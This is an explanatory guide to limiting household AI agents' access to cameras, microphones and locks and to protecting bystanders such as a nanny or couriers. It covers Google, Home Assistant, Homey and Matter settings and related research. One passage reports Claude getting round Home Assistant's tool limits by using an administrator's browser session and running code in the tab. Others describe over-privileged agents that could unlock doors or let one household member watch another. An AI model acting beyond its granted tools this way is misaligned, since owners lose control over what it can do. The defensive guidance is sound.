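# Least privilege and bystander consent for AI agents with household cameras and microphones

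## What household agents sense, and what least privilege and consent mean here

A household agent is an AI system that carries out requests from people in a home by reading data and operating devices. It works through tool calls, each a single request to read something or to act, such as "show the doorbell camera" or "unlock the door". Much of what it reads comes from ambient sensors, which are cameras, microphones, motion detectors and similar devices that record whoever is present, not only the person who uses them. The owner is the person who installs such a device and controls its account. Most of the other people it records had no say in its installation or use.

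Least privilege, a rule from computer security, limits how much a household agent can access. Consent is a separate problem that concerns the people the agent records. An owner can restrict the agent carefully and still have it record a visitor who never agreed to be recorded.

### From stored clips to searchable text

Home cameras have sent alerts for years. Google's *Learn how Nest cameras detect sound and motion* describes the older software, which filters out regular noise such as a running air conditioner and looks for sudden changes. When a person walks into view or a dog barks, it sends the owner an alert with a label and a clip. The owner has to watch the clip to learn anything more, and few people would watch a month of clips.

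Language models removed that obstacle. As of November 2026, Google's Gemini models write a description of each event a home camera records, so that "activity or animal detected" becomes "dog barking and digging in garden", according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*. Shorter versions go out as phone notifications. A summary called Home Brief arrives every evening, and a search box called Ask Home takes questions in ordinary language, such as when the dog walker came by. Google's *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini* includes a sample question about whether the children left their bikes in the driveway. The features require the most expensive subscription and are available in 20 countries. An adult administrator has to turn them on and can choose which cameras get them.

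Google Home's camera descriptions began to include sound that month. *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (Sharma, 2026) reported on 17 November that an owner could now ask when glass broke in the hallway and find the recording. Google supports nine sounds, including footsteps, a doorbell, screaming or crying, and gunshots, but not spoken words. A sound cannot start a recording by itself. Motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle has to trigger the camera first, and the microphone has to be on. If someone fell outside the frame and cried out, the cry would therefore not be described unless something in view had already triggered the camera.

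Cameras can also trigger actions. Android Authority reported that people with early access to Gemini in Google Home can describe an event in their own words, such as a car door left open or a raccoon in a certain spot, and have it launch any Google Home routine. If the system misreads the picture, the routine could send a message or operate other devices in the home by mistake.

*Gemini for home google nest camera hands on*, a November 2025 review in The Verge, found the alerts mostly accurate, but the software mistook a dog for a fox. While a parcel sat on the step awaiting collection, it reported that everyone who approached was delivering it. Its Halloween summary also placed the reviewer's daughter in a scene where she wasn't present. This was an early release, and those errors may be gone. Still, someone searching an archive reads the written description first and may never open the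 clip to check it.

### An invented household

The later steps use an invented household as an example. Two adults, one of them the owner, live there with a child and a grandparent, and a nanny works there three days a week. The devices are a doorbell camera, a living-room camera, a kitchen speaker, a robot vacuum with a camera, motion and door sensors, lights and a lock. Forty people pass the door each day.

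The agent's four tasks are to report parcels, switch off lights in empty rooms, confirm that the child is home, and call for help if the grandparent falls.

None of these sounds like surveillance of the street, but a user can type a question to search weeks of footage of passers-by. Google mentions video histories of up to 60 days. If forty people a day pass a doorbell camera and it records them all, a 60-day history would show someone passing 2,400 times.

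### The path of one doorbell clip

Suppose a courier brings a parcel at two in the afternoon, the nanny opens the door, and the household's cameras are Google's.

Control over the sensor itself is mostly physical. Google has committed to sending video only after someone in the home turns on the camera or a feature that needs it, and to showing a clear signal, such as a green light, while video is being sent. People inside the house may be able to reach a device's buttons, and a visitor such as the courier can notice the light.

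Some data stays on the device. After set-up, the Nest Hub Max, a smart display, matches faces without sending images to Google. Home devices also share some data over the local network, such as whether something in a room is moving. But Google stores the courier's clip, because the household pays for a video history.

The company's servers store the clip with information derived from it: detections of people, objects, sounds and motion, and facial recognition data if the owner has enabled it. More people can reach the clip than an owner might expect. Google reserves the Gemini camera features in its app for adult administrators, but it says household members whose voices the system recognises can search and view video history on a smart display, and the owner can extend this to others in the home. Google also says outside companies can receive footage if the owner "or a member of your home"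 gives permission, so the owner's agreement is not always necessary. Google may also share information for legal reasons. Some customers have other companies to consider too. *Gemini for Home Joins AT&T Smart Security Platform* (Chen, 2026) reported that AT&T's home security service, which includes professional monitoring by Abode, was getting the same descriptions and search in November.

A Gemini model then processes the footage and writes a description such as "Person leaving package on porch". Human reviewers may read and annotate people's interactions with Gemini for Home. Google keeps video, audio and personally identifiable information out of that review and out of model improvement unless the account holder separately consents, but the courier and the nanny have no setting for giving or refusing consent.

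The agent's memory is mostly text. If someone asks the kitchen speaker who came to the door, Google collects a transcript of the question and the reply. It keeps these records for 18 months by default, but the user can choose 3 or 36 months, turn off automatic deletion, or turn off the history. With the history off, Google still keeps the records for up to 24 hours. The transcript of an answer about a courier may therefore be kept more than a year longer than the video of the visit.

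The last step is an action, such as sending a notification to the owner's phone, changing a light, or speaking a reply aloud in the kitchen. Account permissions do little to limit who receives a spoken reply, since anyone in the room can hear it.

### Least privilege

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for systems that several people share. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Under a companion principle, designers should start from no access and have a reason for each permission. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, the program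 fails and somebody notices, whereas a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed.

For a household agent, least privilege means having access only to what the current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. A grant is a standing permission to read or operate a given device. An agent is over-privileged when it holds or uses more access than its task requires. For example, an agent that reports parcels needs only some view of the doorstep. If it also has grants for the living-room camera, the lock and last month's clips, it is over-privileged even if it never uses them, because it could misread a request and use them by mistake.

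The rule is harder to apply here than on a shared computer in 1975, for two reasons. The first is that people often give an agent its job in a sentence. "Is everything all right at home?" could justify checking every sensor in the house, and the wording sets no limit. The second reason is convenience. Schenck (2026), in *Google Home is sorting out issues with speakers, cameras, lights, and more*, reported on 25 November that premium subscribers no longer have to configure all their cameras separately, which saves time but also makes it easier to give a living room the settings chosen for a doorstep.

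The other difficulty is that data can be passed on after the permission check. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a tax adviser who may see a client's income but should not pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They found few systems that could enforce such a limit, and those did so only in part. A description from a doorbell camera poses the same problem once it appears in a notification, because the camera's permissions no longer apply there.

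Least privilege also does not require bystanders' consent. If an agent needs the living-room camera to detect falls, least privilege permits access to it, even if the camera records the nanny throughout her working day.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of privacy fills part of that gap. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of its social setting, such as health care, education or family life. A full statement of a norm specifies five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary* defines the transmission principle as the condition that governs the flow. Confidentiality is one example.

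Applied to the courier's visit, with and without the camera, the parameters come out like this:

| Parameter | The visit without a camera | The visit as a searchable clip |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The courier | The courier and the nanny |
| Sender | The courier, by coming to the door | The owner, through the doorbell camera |
| Recipient | The nanny, who answers | The owner, household members with access, Google |
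| Type of information | Someone has brought a parcel | Appearance, time, sounds, a written description |
| Transmission principle | Each sees the other, and neither records | The viewer is out of sight, and the clip stays |

Nissenbaum argues that video cameras change the transmission principle even for people already in plain view, such as a courier at the door, because they can no longer see who sees them. Under the theory, that change alone is not enough to condemn a doorbell camera. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that all collection violates privacy, and a parcel alert to the person who ordered the parcel looks harmless. Searching a month of clips to check whether the courier dawdles is harder to defend, though the camera and the doorstep are the same.

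The theory is harder to apply in homes, however. Nissenbaum warns that contexts are not places. On a weekday afternoon, a living room can be both a family's home and a nanny's workplace, with different norms for each. The five parameters show exactly what a new device changes, but deciding whether the change is legitimate still requires arguing about what the people in the room are there to do.

Inference is another weakness, as Nissenbaum concedes. Norms attach to meaningful types of information, and a raw signal from a motion detector appears to mean nothing, but a few weeks of such signals from the hallway could reveal how often the grandparent gets up at night. Language models are good at turning scattered readings into statements like that.

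### Who counts as a bystander

In *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes*, Saqib, He and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 papers and found that researchers use "bystander" in several incompatible ways. Their own broad definition is the useful one here: a bystander is a person whom a device records or affects but who has no say in its installation or settings. Some bystanders visit, some live in the home, and some, like the forty people who pass the door, have no dealings with the household.

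The word "bystander" covers people in very different positions, so Pierce, Weizenegger and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Adjacent Actor Privacy*, prefer "adjacent actors" for the whole group. In their account, a person who walks through the frame by accident is a bystander in the narrow sense. A courier who stands at the doorbell knowing that the owner may be watching is closer to an incidental user. A nanny whom the owner deliberately monitors is a surveilled subject, who may have little control and a lot to lose. A spouse may be a co-user with some control and some of the benefit, and may also use the system against the person who bought it.

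Guests are in a different position from nannies, who would have to object to an employer. Saqib and colleagues note that friends and relatives are usually on fairly equal terms with the owner, so they worry less about malice, but they hesitate to object for fear of straining the relationship.

These categories are more a way of sorting cases than a measured result. Pierce and colleagues built theirs from scenarios and earlier interviews, and tried out their designs with 11 people. The review draws on far more research, but 29 of the 39 studies that named their participants' countries recruited only in the Global North.

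For agents, the most important point is that people's roles change with use. A doorbell camera installed to watch for parcels incidentally records the nanny. If the owner then asks the agent, "when did the nanny arrive this week?", she becomes a subject of surveillance, even though no one has added a sensor or granted a new permission.

### What consent requires

Valid consent requires information, a real choice and the ability to withdraw, and bystanders often lack all three. Saqib and colleagues found that owners frequently don't mention their devices, and that bystanders who know about them may feel they have to go along. Awkwardness then makes it hard to withdraw consent. Employers may also treat a domestic worker's signed contract, or the worker turning up after hearing about the camera, as consent. In a study by Chiang and colleagues, which the review covers, participants who had to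 trade these elements off against each other cared most about whether consent was freely given.

Set-up screens do not obtain bystanders' consent. When the owner accepts the Gemini for Home disclosures, the acknowledgment covers "all current and future devices and users in the home". Google advises the owner to discuss the disclosures with the rest of the household, including children and guests, and says the owner may also have to put up a notice or obtain visitors' explicit consent, depending on the law and the purpose. Google leaves these steps to the owner, and if nobody has the conversation, the grandparent, the child and the nanny are neither informed nor asked for consent.

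Withdrawal is the hardest part of consent to honour when an agent is involved. The grandparent might welcome fall detection in January and want it gone by March. Switching off the camera stops new footage, but earlier clips, descriptions and transcripts can remain, each with its own deletion setting. Consent cannot protect the forty people outside, because the camera records them before anyone can ask. Their protection depends on where the owner points the camera and whether the task needs a camera.

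## Choosing sensors that reveal no more than the task needs

Whether a task needs a camera depends on what information the agent requires. To switch off lights in empty rooms, it needs only to detect whether each room is occupied. A camera can do that, but it also shows who was there and what they were doing, while a motion sensor reveals little else. The owner can therefore write down the information each task requires, choose the sensor that provides it while revealing the least else, and then consider what that sensor will miss and how much a miss would matter. If only a camera will work, the owner can have its output reduced to the required information before any data leaves the house.

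Most tasks seem to need much less than video. In *Peekaboo*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022) collected more than 200 smart-home uses from research papers and interviews, and worked out what data each would have to send to a company's servers. Only 4 of 37 camera uses needed the raw picture. For example, a lighting app needs a brightness value, and a water-leak detection app needs only the part of the picture showing the floor. The researchers made these judgements themselves, many about products that didn't exist yet, and did not consider an agent that answers whatever question a user types.

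### What each sensor reveals and misses

Five kinds of sensor cover most household tasks. Radar, the least familiar of them indoors, sends out radio waves and uses the reflections to detect where people are and how they move.

| Sensor | What it reveals about people | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Door contact | When someone opened or closed the door | Who it was, and whether they went in or out |
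| Motion sensor | When someone moved in the room | Who it was, how many there were, anyone sitting still |
| Radar | Position and movement, sometimes breathing | Faces and speech |
| Microphone | Conversations, voices, who is visiting | Anyone who keeps quiet |
| Camera | Faces, clothes, belongings, what people do together | Anything outside the frame or behind furniture |

The order is only rough. A contact sensor on the door the nanny uses can record her hours about as well as a time clock, while a camera pointed at a boiler gauge records nobody. A microphone can also pick up people in the next room, whom a camera would not see.

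### Controls on the device

A shutter over the lens is the easiest control for a visitor to check. A mute switch can cut power to a microphone, but with a software setting, people in the room have to trust the app. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, read the public documentation of 86 smart-home products and found 18 that described a physical privacy control. Fourteen had a microphone mute button, and three had a way to cover or retract the lens. Google's Nest Hub Max has a slide switch that turns off the camera and microphone together, and nobody can turn them back on remotely. More expensive products did not reliably have better protection. The 86 products include light bulbs and kettles, so these counts are weak evidence of how common such controls are on cameras and speakers alone. Some makers may also leave a control out of their documentation.

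Zones within the picture come in two kinds, which owners can easily confuse. On Google's cameras, an activity zone determines which movement triggers an alert. Sharma reported that Google has made the boundaries more precise on its newest wired cameras, to cut false alerts from movement just outside. But someone walking past at the edge of the frame can still appear in a clip that the courier triggered. The forty people who pass the household's door each day would benefit more from a privacy zone, an area where the camera collects nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that feature in the documentation of only seven products, including some from TP-Link and Reolink. Tilting the camera down towards the step can have much the same effect.

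Another control is to process data on the device, but often only the first stage of processing happens there. Of the 86 products, 27 were documented as doing some processing on the device, and only 11 as doing all of it locally. Nest's wired doorbell, for instance, recognises people, parcels, animals and vehicles on the device before streaming any video.

A company can also remove local processing. Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, reported that Amazon was ending a setting that had kept some Echo owners' voice commands on the speaker. From 28 March 2025, the recordings had to go to Amazon's servers. In an email to customers, quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, Amazon attributed the change to new generative AI features that need its cloud. Amazon moved owners who did nothing to a setting called "Don't save recordings", which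 limits storage but still sends audio out of the home. An owner who relies on a software setting should check it after updates.

### Recording without the wake word

A wake word such as "Alexa" works as a filter on the microphone. *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening* (McClure, 2026) explains that the speaker constantly listens for the wake word but does not constantly record. The protection therefore depends on how often the speaker mistakes other sounds for the wake word.

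In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured accidental activations in seven smart speakers running the assistants of Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. They played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, more than a million words, at about the volume of a casual conversation, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They filmed the speakers to detect when their lights came on, and discarded any activation where the subtitles contained the real wake word. They also checked network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, the recordings listed in the user's account.

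The speakers misfired up to 0.95 times an hour. At that rate, a kitchen speaker near a television that is on for four hours a day would start listening by mistake about four times a day. Most misfires were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to catch part of a private conversation. They were also hard to predict, because most did not recur consistently when the researchers played the same audio again. The lights were fairly reliable. On the Amazon and Google devices, over 96% of misfires showed up both on camera and in the account's recordings, so a visitor who was looking would usually have been warned.

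Some assistants check the wake word a second time on the company's servers. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of 11 smart speakers, therefore separated false triggers that only the device accepted from those that the servers accepted too. This second check can stop the assistant from answering, but the audio has already left the home by then.

Those speakers and their software are now six years old, but newer evidence suggests the problem persists. Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, tested filters that review a request after the assistant has transcribed it, using 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, 1,309 of which human annotators had labelled unintentional. One filter, built on a language model, caught 55% of the unintentional interactions, the best result at the settings they reported. It also blocked 21% of genuine requests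 made in difficult conditions, such as background noise. When the researchers let it learn from reactions such as a user saying "stop", it blocked only 7% of those requests at the same setting but caught just 43% of the unintentional interactions. The sample cannot show how often a speaker activates by mistake in a home, and because these filters work on a transcript, the speech has already been processed by the time they run.

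Complaints about accidental activation have continued. In January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a lawsuit over Google Assistant mishearing its wake words on phones. It denied wrongdoing, and a judge still had to approve the deal, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). In October, Keverenge's *Big surprise* (2026) reported that an owner of three pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses had found ordinary conversations saved as audio and text, although nobody had said "Hey Meta". Several others described similar activations. Meta said it had resolved the issue but did not explain it, and Android Authority had neither reproduced the fault nor seen evidence that it was widespread. Muting a home's own speaker would not stop a guest's glasses from recording in this way.

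### Filtering a doorbell's pictures

Peekaboo, the system that Jin and colleagues built, moves the filter out of the individual device. It puts a small computer, the hub, between the home's devices and the internet. Anyone who writes an app for it has to supply a manifest, a short text file that states what data the app collects, how the hub should process it and where the result goes. The hub assembles the process from 16 fixed operations and sends out only what the manifest declares. For a doorbell app that recognises visitors, it works like this:

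1. When the scene changes, the camera passes a picture to the hub.
2. The hub looks for faces and marks where they are.
3. It crops out the marked faces and drops the rest of the picture.
4. It sends the cropped faces to the one web address in the manifest.

If the hub finds no face, it sends nothing. A manifest can also make one signal depend on another. For example, a baby monitor can send sound only when the hub detects crying. The hub can add its own limits, such as sending no doorbell pictures between five and seven in the evening, when the family comes home.

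Jin and colleagues tested the doorbell filter on a million surveillance images. The filter cut 12 GB of pictures to 64,000 face images totalling 200 MB. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed faces and false detections, was 94.3%, against 95.3% for Microsoft's cloud service. The hub cost about $100.

The saving in data overstates the gain in privacy, because faces still leave the house, and they are the part of the picture that best identifies the courier. The invented household needs a different filter to detect parcels. Step 2 should look for a parcel, step 3 should replace the picture with the result, and step 4 should send only "parcel present". Peekaboo has an operation for that replacement, but the hub would need a reliable parcel detector.

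The design also assumes that nobody has tampered with the hub and that no device can bypass it. A camera that sends video straight to its maker violates the second assumption.

Peekaboo was one of many such projects. In *SoK*, Zavalyshyn, Legay and colleagues (2022) described a decade of interest in home hubs that protect privacy. But little of this work seems to have reached commercial products. Zhang and colleagues compared 117 research papers with the 86 products in their sample and did not find the more advanced academic designs in the products' documentation. Manufacturers mostly described ways to manage or delete data after collecting it. The research also had practical gaps. Only 11 of the papers discussed conflicts with existing smart-home standards, and 27 called for an extra local server. An owner who wants a "parcel present" filter may therefore have to build one, or settle for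 a camera that does all its processing locally.

### Whether weaker sensors make a worse agent

An agent that receives less information can answer fewer questions. If it gets only "parcel present", it cannot say when the dog walker came. Some owners will miss that feature, but the same limit keeps them from using the doorbell camera to check when the nanny arrived.

How much performance suffers depends on the task and on how much detail the filter removes. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a simulated robot follow directions through buildings while they made its camera picture coarser. Mild pixelation lowered its success rate from 66% to 63%, and a stronger setting lowered it to 46%. In a second set of buildings, mild pixelation raised success from 51% to 59%, so small differences may not mean much. The larger drop from the stronger setting appeared in both sets. The experiment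 did not measure how much privacy each setting gained, so it can't show which one the owner of a robot vacuum should choose. The results do suggest trying a slightly blurred picture before assuming that the machine needs a sharp one.

The objection is more serious when a mistake could injure someone. Jin and colleagues would not use their own filters for fall detection for older people, because the models on a home hub may be less accurate than those in the cloud. Fan and colleagues put bedrooms and bathrooms in their most restricted category and propose cutting off video there, so that a robot would rely on laser distance measurements or sparse depth maps. In their physical test, one example task was to check each room for falls, but the privacy rules barred the robot from the bedroom, so it could not have found anyone who fell there.

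For falls, reliability has to come before privacy, but that doesn't necessarily make a camera the best choice. The living-room camera cannot see into the bathroom, and the grandparent may reasonably refuse one there. A wearable alarm can go into every room but only helps if the grandparent is wearing it. Radar could cover the bathroom without taking a picture, but it has to distinguish a fall from someone kneeling to pick up a towel. The household should compare missed falls and false alarms in its own rooms, using safe simulated falls, and ask the grandparent which device they would tolerate.

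Two sensors can also be used together. When the wearable detects a fall, it could raise the alarm and switch on the living-room camera so that someone can check. The camera would then film for a few minutes after an alarm instead of throughout the nanny's working day. But if the wearable misses the fall, the camera stays off too.

### The four household tasks

For the invented household, the choices might look like this:

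| Task | Signal chosen | What it reveals | What it cannot do | Camera? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report parcels | Doorbell camera aimed at the step, reduced to "parcel present" | That a parcel is there, and since when | Say who brought it or took it | Yes |
| Switch off lights in empty rooms | Motion sensor in each room | When someone moved there | Notice a person sitting still | No |
| Confirm that the child is home | The child's own code on the lock | When someone used that code | Prove that the child used it, or stayed in | No |
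| Call for help after a fall | Wearable alarm, if it does well in the trial | The grandparent's movements | Work when the grandparent takes it off | As a check after an alarm, or full-time if the trial shows too many missed falls |

The parcel task needs a camera only because the household wants to know whether a parcel is still on the step. If the household only needed to know that a parcel had arrived, the delivery company's message would be enough. But access to the owner's whole inbox could reveal far more to the agent than the doorbell camera does, so the owner would have to forward only the delivery notices.

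The motion sensor can miss someone sitting still, which matters most in the evening, when the grandparent may read for an hour. If the lights go out, they have to get up in the dark, so a long delay makes sense in that room. For the child, a door contact would reveal even less than a lock code, but it can't distinguish the child from the nanny.

None of the four tasks requires the kitchen speaker or the vacuum's camera. The owner can mute the speaker when nobody is using it. The vacuum may need its camera to navigate, but the agent doesn't need to see the pictures.

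## Granting an agent access to devices, rooms and hours

After choosing the sensors, the owner decides which of them the agent may use, and how. A complete grant specifies the device and room, whether the agent may operate the device or only read it, at what hours, for whom, and until when. An example is "The agent may tell the two adults whether a parcel is on the front step, between eight in the morning and eight at night, until the end of June." If the owner leaves something out, the widest reading usually applies. For instance, a grant with no end date lasts until somebody remembers to revoke it.

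An agent that can read the living-room camera may do more harm than one that can switch a lamp, so permission to read a device is not always safer than permission to control one. Limiting access by room is also imprecise, because a camera listed under "hallway" may see into the living room when the door is open.

### Over-privileged apps on SmartThings

Smart-home platforms gave apps too much access before AI agents arrived. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined 499 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform and found that more than 55% were over-privileged because the platform grouped permissions too coarsely. For example, an app that only needed to lock a door was also given permission to unlock it.

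SmartThings also had a fault that gave an app access to everything a device could do, even if the owner had connected the two for only one purpose. The researchers wrote an app that appeared to monitor batteries and used it to steal door lock codes. In other attacks, they planted a new lock code, switched off a home's vacation mode and set off a false fire alarm.

The 55% are apps that held access they didn't use, and most of them were probably harmless. SmartThings has since retired that app system. But unused permissions are riskier when an agent holds them. A simple locking app has no instruction to unlock the door, so its access to the unlock command matters mainly if an attacker takes over the app. An agent could use that command after misreading a request.

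### Home Assistant's settings

Home Assistant is free home-hub software that people run on their own hardware. It connects to AI apps such as Claude and ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI apps to outside tools and data. Home Assistant's October 2026 release made the connection easier. In *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison*, Grumiaux (2026) advised owners to check a few settings before giving an assistant access to their equipment.

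Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, as of November 2026, describes two built-in sets of tools. The first, Device control, can read and operate only the entities that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. An entity is a single sensor or function, so an owner can expose a lock's battery level without exposing the lock itself. SmartThings did not allow this in 2016. The second set, called Home Assistant, is available only to administrators and can read every entity, the logs and the history, and perform any action.

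Three settings decide what an AI app gets at the main web address:

| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Expose all AI tools | On | Offers both sets, plus any that other software adds later |
| Require an administrator account | On | Lets only administrators connect an AI app |
| Read-only | Off | When on, removes every tool that can change something |

The administrator requirement limits who can connect an agent rather than what the agent can do. An owner who meets it by signing in as an administrator gives the app access to the broader set of tools. Households that connected an AI app before these settings existed may have different values, because Home Assistant left the first two settings off to keep their apps working.

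Each set of tools also has its own web address, and none of the three settings applies to those addresses. If an owner turns on Read-only but pastes the Device control address into the AI app, the agent can still operate every exposed device. That address is also the only one that never requires an administrator, so anyone in the home with an ordinary account could connect their own AI app to it.

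### What an owner grants by accepting the defaults

Suppose the invented household's owner connects its devices to Home Assistant, accepts the defaults and signs in. The agent can now read every entity, including those the owner kept from the voice assistant. It can work out from the front door's history when the nanny came and went. It can also do anything on Home Assistant's *List of available actions*, which ranges from turning on a light to restarting the system and, with one brand of security camera, taking a new picture. The agent can operate locks too. *J'ai laissé une IA prendre le contrôle de ma maison connectée* (Grumiaux, 2026) describes a test of a set-up in which Claude could operate one. This access is not limited to certain hours and does not expire.

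In the AI app, Claude still asks the user before it uses a tool, unless the user has told it to always allow that tool. This is a check on single actions and doesn't narrow the access already granted.

An agent's access can also widen after the owner grants it. In September 2025, a language model could summarise the sensors that the owner had exposed to the voice assistant, according to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025). By November 2026 an assistant could find and call any available action, and in December it could also add integrations, the software that links a brand of device or a service to the hub. The November notes, reposted in Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026), advise owners to give an assistant "the access you are comfortable with and no more", but the December change may have widened the access that an owner chose in November.

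Some tasks, such as auditing a smart home's setup, require access to the whole home. For Android Authority's *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, a reviewer asked Claude in June 2026 to check a neglected system, and it found one television registered three times and lights that weren't assigned to a room. An owner could grant this broader access for an afternoon of repairs and then revoke it, since the agent doesn't need it to report parcels.

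The same test showed a way around the settings. At the time, Home Assistant's own tools could only read and control devices, so Claude couldn't use them to save a new automation. The reviewer let it use a web browser, and it built the automation through Home Assistant's pages. When its typing scrambled the text, it ran code in the browser tab to paste the correct version. MCP settings apply only to the MCP connection, so an agent that can also use a browser where the owner is logged in as administrator has the owner's access.

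### Google, Homey and the Matter standard

Google gives owners finer control over ordinary apps than over AI agents. According to Google's *Permissions API*, the owner of a home chooses which types of device an app may use, and can allow or refuse sensitive devices, such as locks, one at a time. An approved app can request only the types Google has cleared it for, and Google tells developers not to request data they don't need. An app still in testing gets access to every supported device in the home, but only 100 registered testers can use it.

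On 16 September 2026, Google opened early access to Home MCP, a separate connection for outside AI agents. A connected agent can access every device and its event history, according to *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026). Google blocks these agents from unlocking doors and warns in its set-up guide of "unexpected or even undesired behaviour". The service began with US subscribers to the most expensive plan, who have to create their own developer project to use it.

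Homey, which makes home hubs, asks the owner to sign in with a Homey account. The agent can then check and control devices and start the owner's automations. Homey doesn't mention a way to exclude a device in its announcement.

| Connection | Devices the agent reaches | Can the agent unlock a door? |
|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant, defaults | All | Yes |
| Home Assistant, Device control only | Those the owner exposed | Only if the owner exposed the lock |
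| Google Home MCP | All | No |
| Homey | The account's devices | The announcement doesn't exclude it |

Google's approach protects better against an agent that lets in a burglar, and it works even if the owner changes no settings. It does little for the nanny's privacy, because the event history shows when the nanny comes and goes. Home Assistant can protect both the household and the nanny, but only if the owner changes the defaults.

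Beneath these platforms, many newer devices have permissions of their own. Matter, a standard that lets devices from different makers work together, has four main access levels:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| View | Reading the device's state |
| Operate | Using its normal functions, such as switching a lamp |
| Manage | Changing its lasting settings |
| Administer | Deciding who else has access |

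Each device stores a list of the controllers that may use it, with an access level for each, and can restrict a controller to certain functions. The levels don't separate locking a door from unlocking it, since both require Operate. Entries in the list can't specify hours or an end date. A Matter lock can attach a weekly schedule to a person's entry code, but this restricts the person using the keypad, not a controller.

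The bigger gap is that a controller is normally a hub or a phone. When an agent sends a command through Home Assistant, the lamp receives it as a command from Home Assistant, with nothing to show whether a person or an agent issued it. Any limit on the agent therefore has to be set in the hub.

### Homes with several members

Google Home divides people into administrators and members. CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* reported that a household can decide whether each member sees activity history, such as camera and lock logs. Children under 13 can join as members and do basic things such as switch lights on and off and play music.

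An agent can undo that division, depending on whose account it uses. If the owner connects an agent and lets it answer through a shared kitchen speaker, a child who may not open the camera history could ask what happened at the front door, and the agent would look it up with the owner's access. An agent may also let one family member watch another much more closely. In one use that Constantin lists from Google's early testers, a parent asks what the children did when they got home and gets the clips back, and a user could ask the same question about a spouse.

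Software typically lets anyone with an administrator account grant access, and that is often whoever set up the system. A household can adopt a fairer rule. The invented household, for example, could require both adults to agree to any grant that covers a shared room, and could give the grandparent a veto over the fall alarm and the camera check because they are the one being watched. The nanny's position is different because her employers make the rules.

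In a survey of 483 people chosen to match the US population, published in 2023, 43% said that someone had used one of their smart-home devices without explicit permission in the past five years. Much of this was trivial, such as a guest putting on a film, and in some cases the owner thought permission was implied. But at least 19% had experienced an incident that left them uncomfortable or upset. The true share may be higher, because the researchers asked each person about only one incident in detail. In the vast majority of those upsetting incidents, the other person was a friend, relative or housemate.

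The survey predates household agents. Most of the incidents involved televisions and speakers, and only 16% of participants owned devices such as smart locks. But the survey does show that most of the people likely to misuse an agent's access would already be inside the house and wouldn't need to break into anything.

Some earlier research, however, suggests that strict controls may be more trouble than they are worth in homes where people get on well, because social norms restrain most misuse. That seems right for the thermostat, but the argument is weak for camera history, because a search leaves no trace that the other person would notice in passing, and because families can stop getting on well.

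### After a separation

One participant in the survey said a partner had obtained the login to a Ring doorbell and used it to watch them come and go. The participant found out when the partner spoke to them through the doorbell. An agent would make this easier, since the partner could ask for a summary of the week instead of checking live video.

When someone moves out, the person who stays needs to remove the former resident's account and any AI apps that person connected, which are easier to forget. Changing a password may not disconnect an app that already holds a token, the digital key it received at sign-in. According to Google, a user can withdraw an app's access through their Google Account, which cuts it off on every phone and in every home, or through the Linked Apps page in the Home app. Home Assistant's long-lived tokens keep working without a new sign-in, but since December its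 owners can see when each was last used. If a token was used recently and nobody in the house recognises it, that is a reason to delete it.

This assumes that the person who stays is an administrator. If the person who left set up the system, the one who stays may have to reset each device and register it to a new account. Sudden changes can also alert an abusive partner, so someone who fears their partner may want to speak to a domestic-abuse service first. Summaries that an agent has already written stay in the other person's chat history even after access is revoked.

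### A narrow grant for the invented household

For the household's four tasks, the agent itself needs surprisingly little. Ordinary automations, with no AI in them, can switch off the lights and handle both the fall alarm and the camera check that follows it. A call for help shouldn't have to wait for a language model to interpret anything. That leaves the agent with three signals to read:

| Signal | Access | Hours | For whom | Until |
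|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Parcel present" | Read | 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. | Both adults | Review after six months |
| "Child's code used today" | Read | 3 to 6 p.m. on school days | Both adults | End of the school year |
| Fall alarm | Read | Always | Both adults | The grandparent withdraws agreement |

The agent gets no access to the lock, the lights, the cameras, the speaker, the vacuum, the logs or the history. In Home Assistant, the owner could set this up as follows:

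1. Create "parcel present" and "child's code used today" as entities of their own, so that the agent never needs the doorbell camera or the lock.
2. Create an account for the agent without administrator rights.
3. Stop exposing every entity except the three signals. Since November, an owner can select many at once.
4. For the main address, turn off "Expose all AI tools", select only Device control, turn off the administrator requirement and turn on Read-only.
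5. Connect the AI app to the main address and sign in with the agent's account.
6. Check the snapshot that Home Assistant provides of what the app can see. It should list three things.

Because the agent has a separate account, Home Assistant will refuse it access to the broader set of tools if someone later pastes in their address by mistake.

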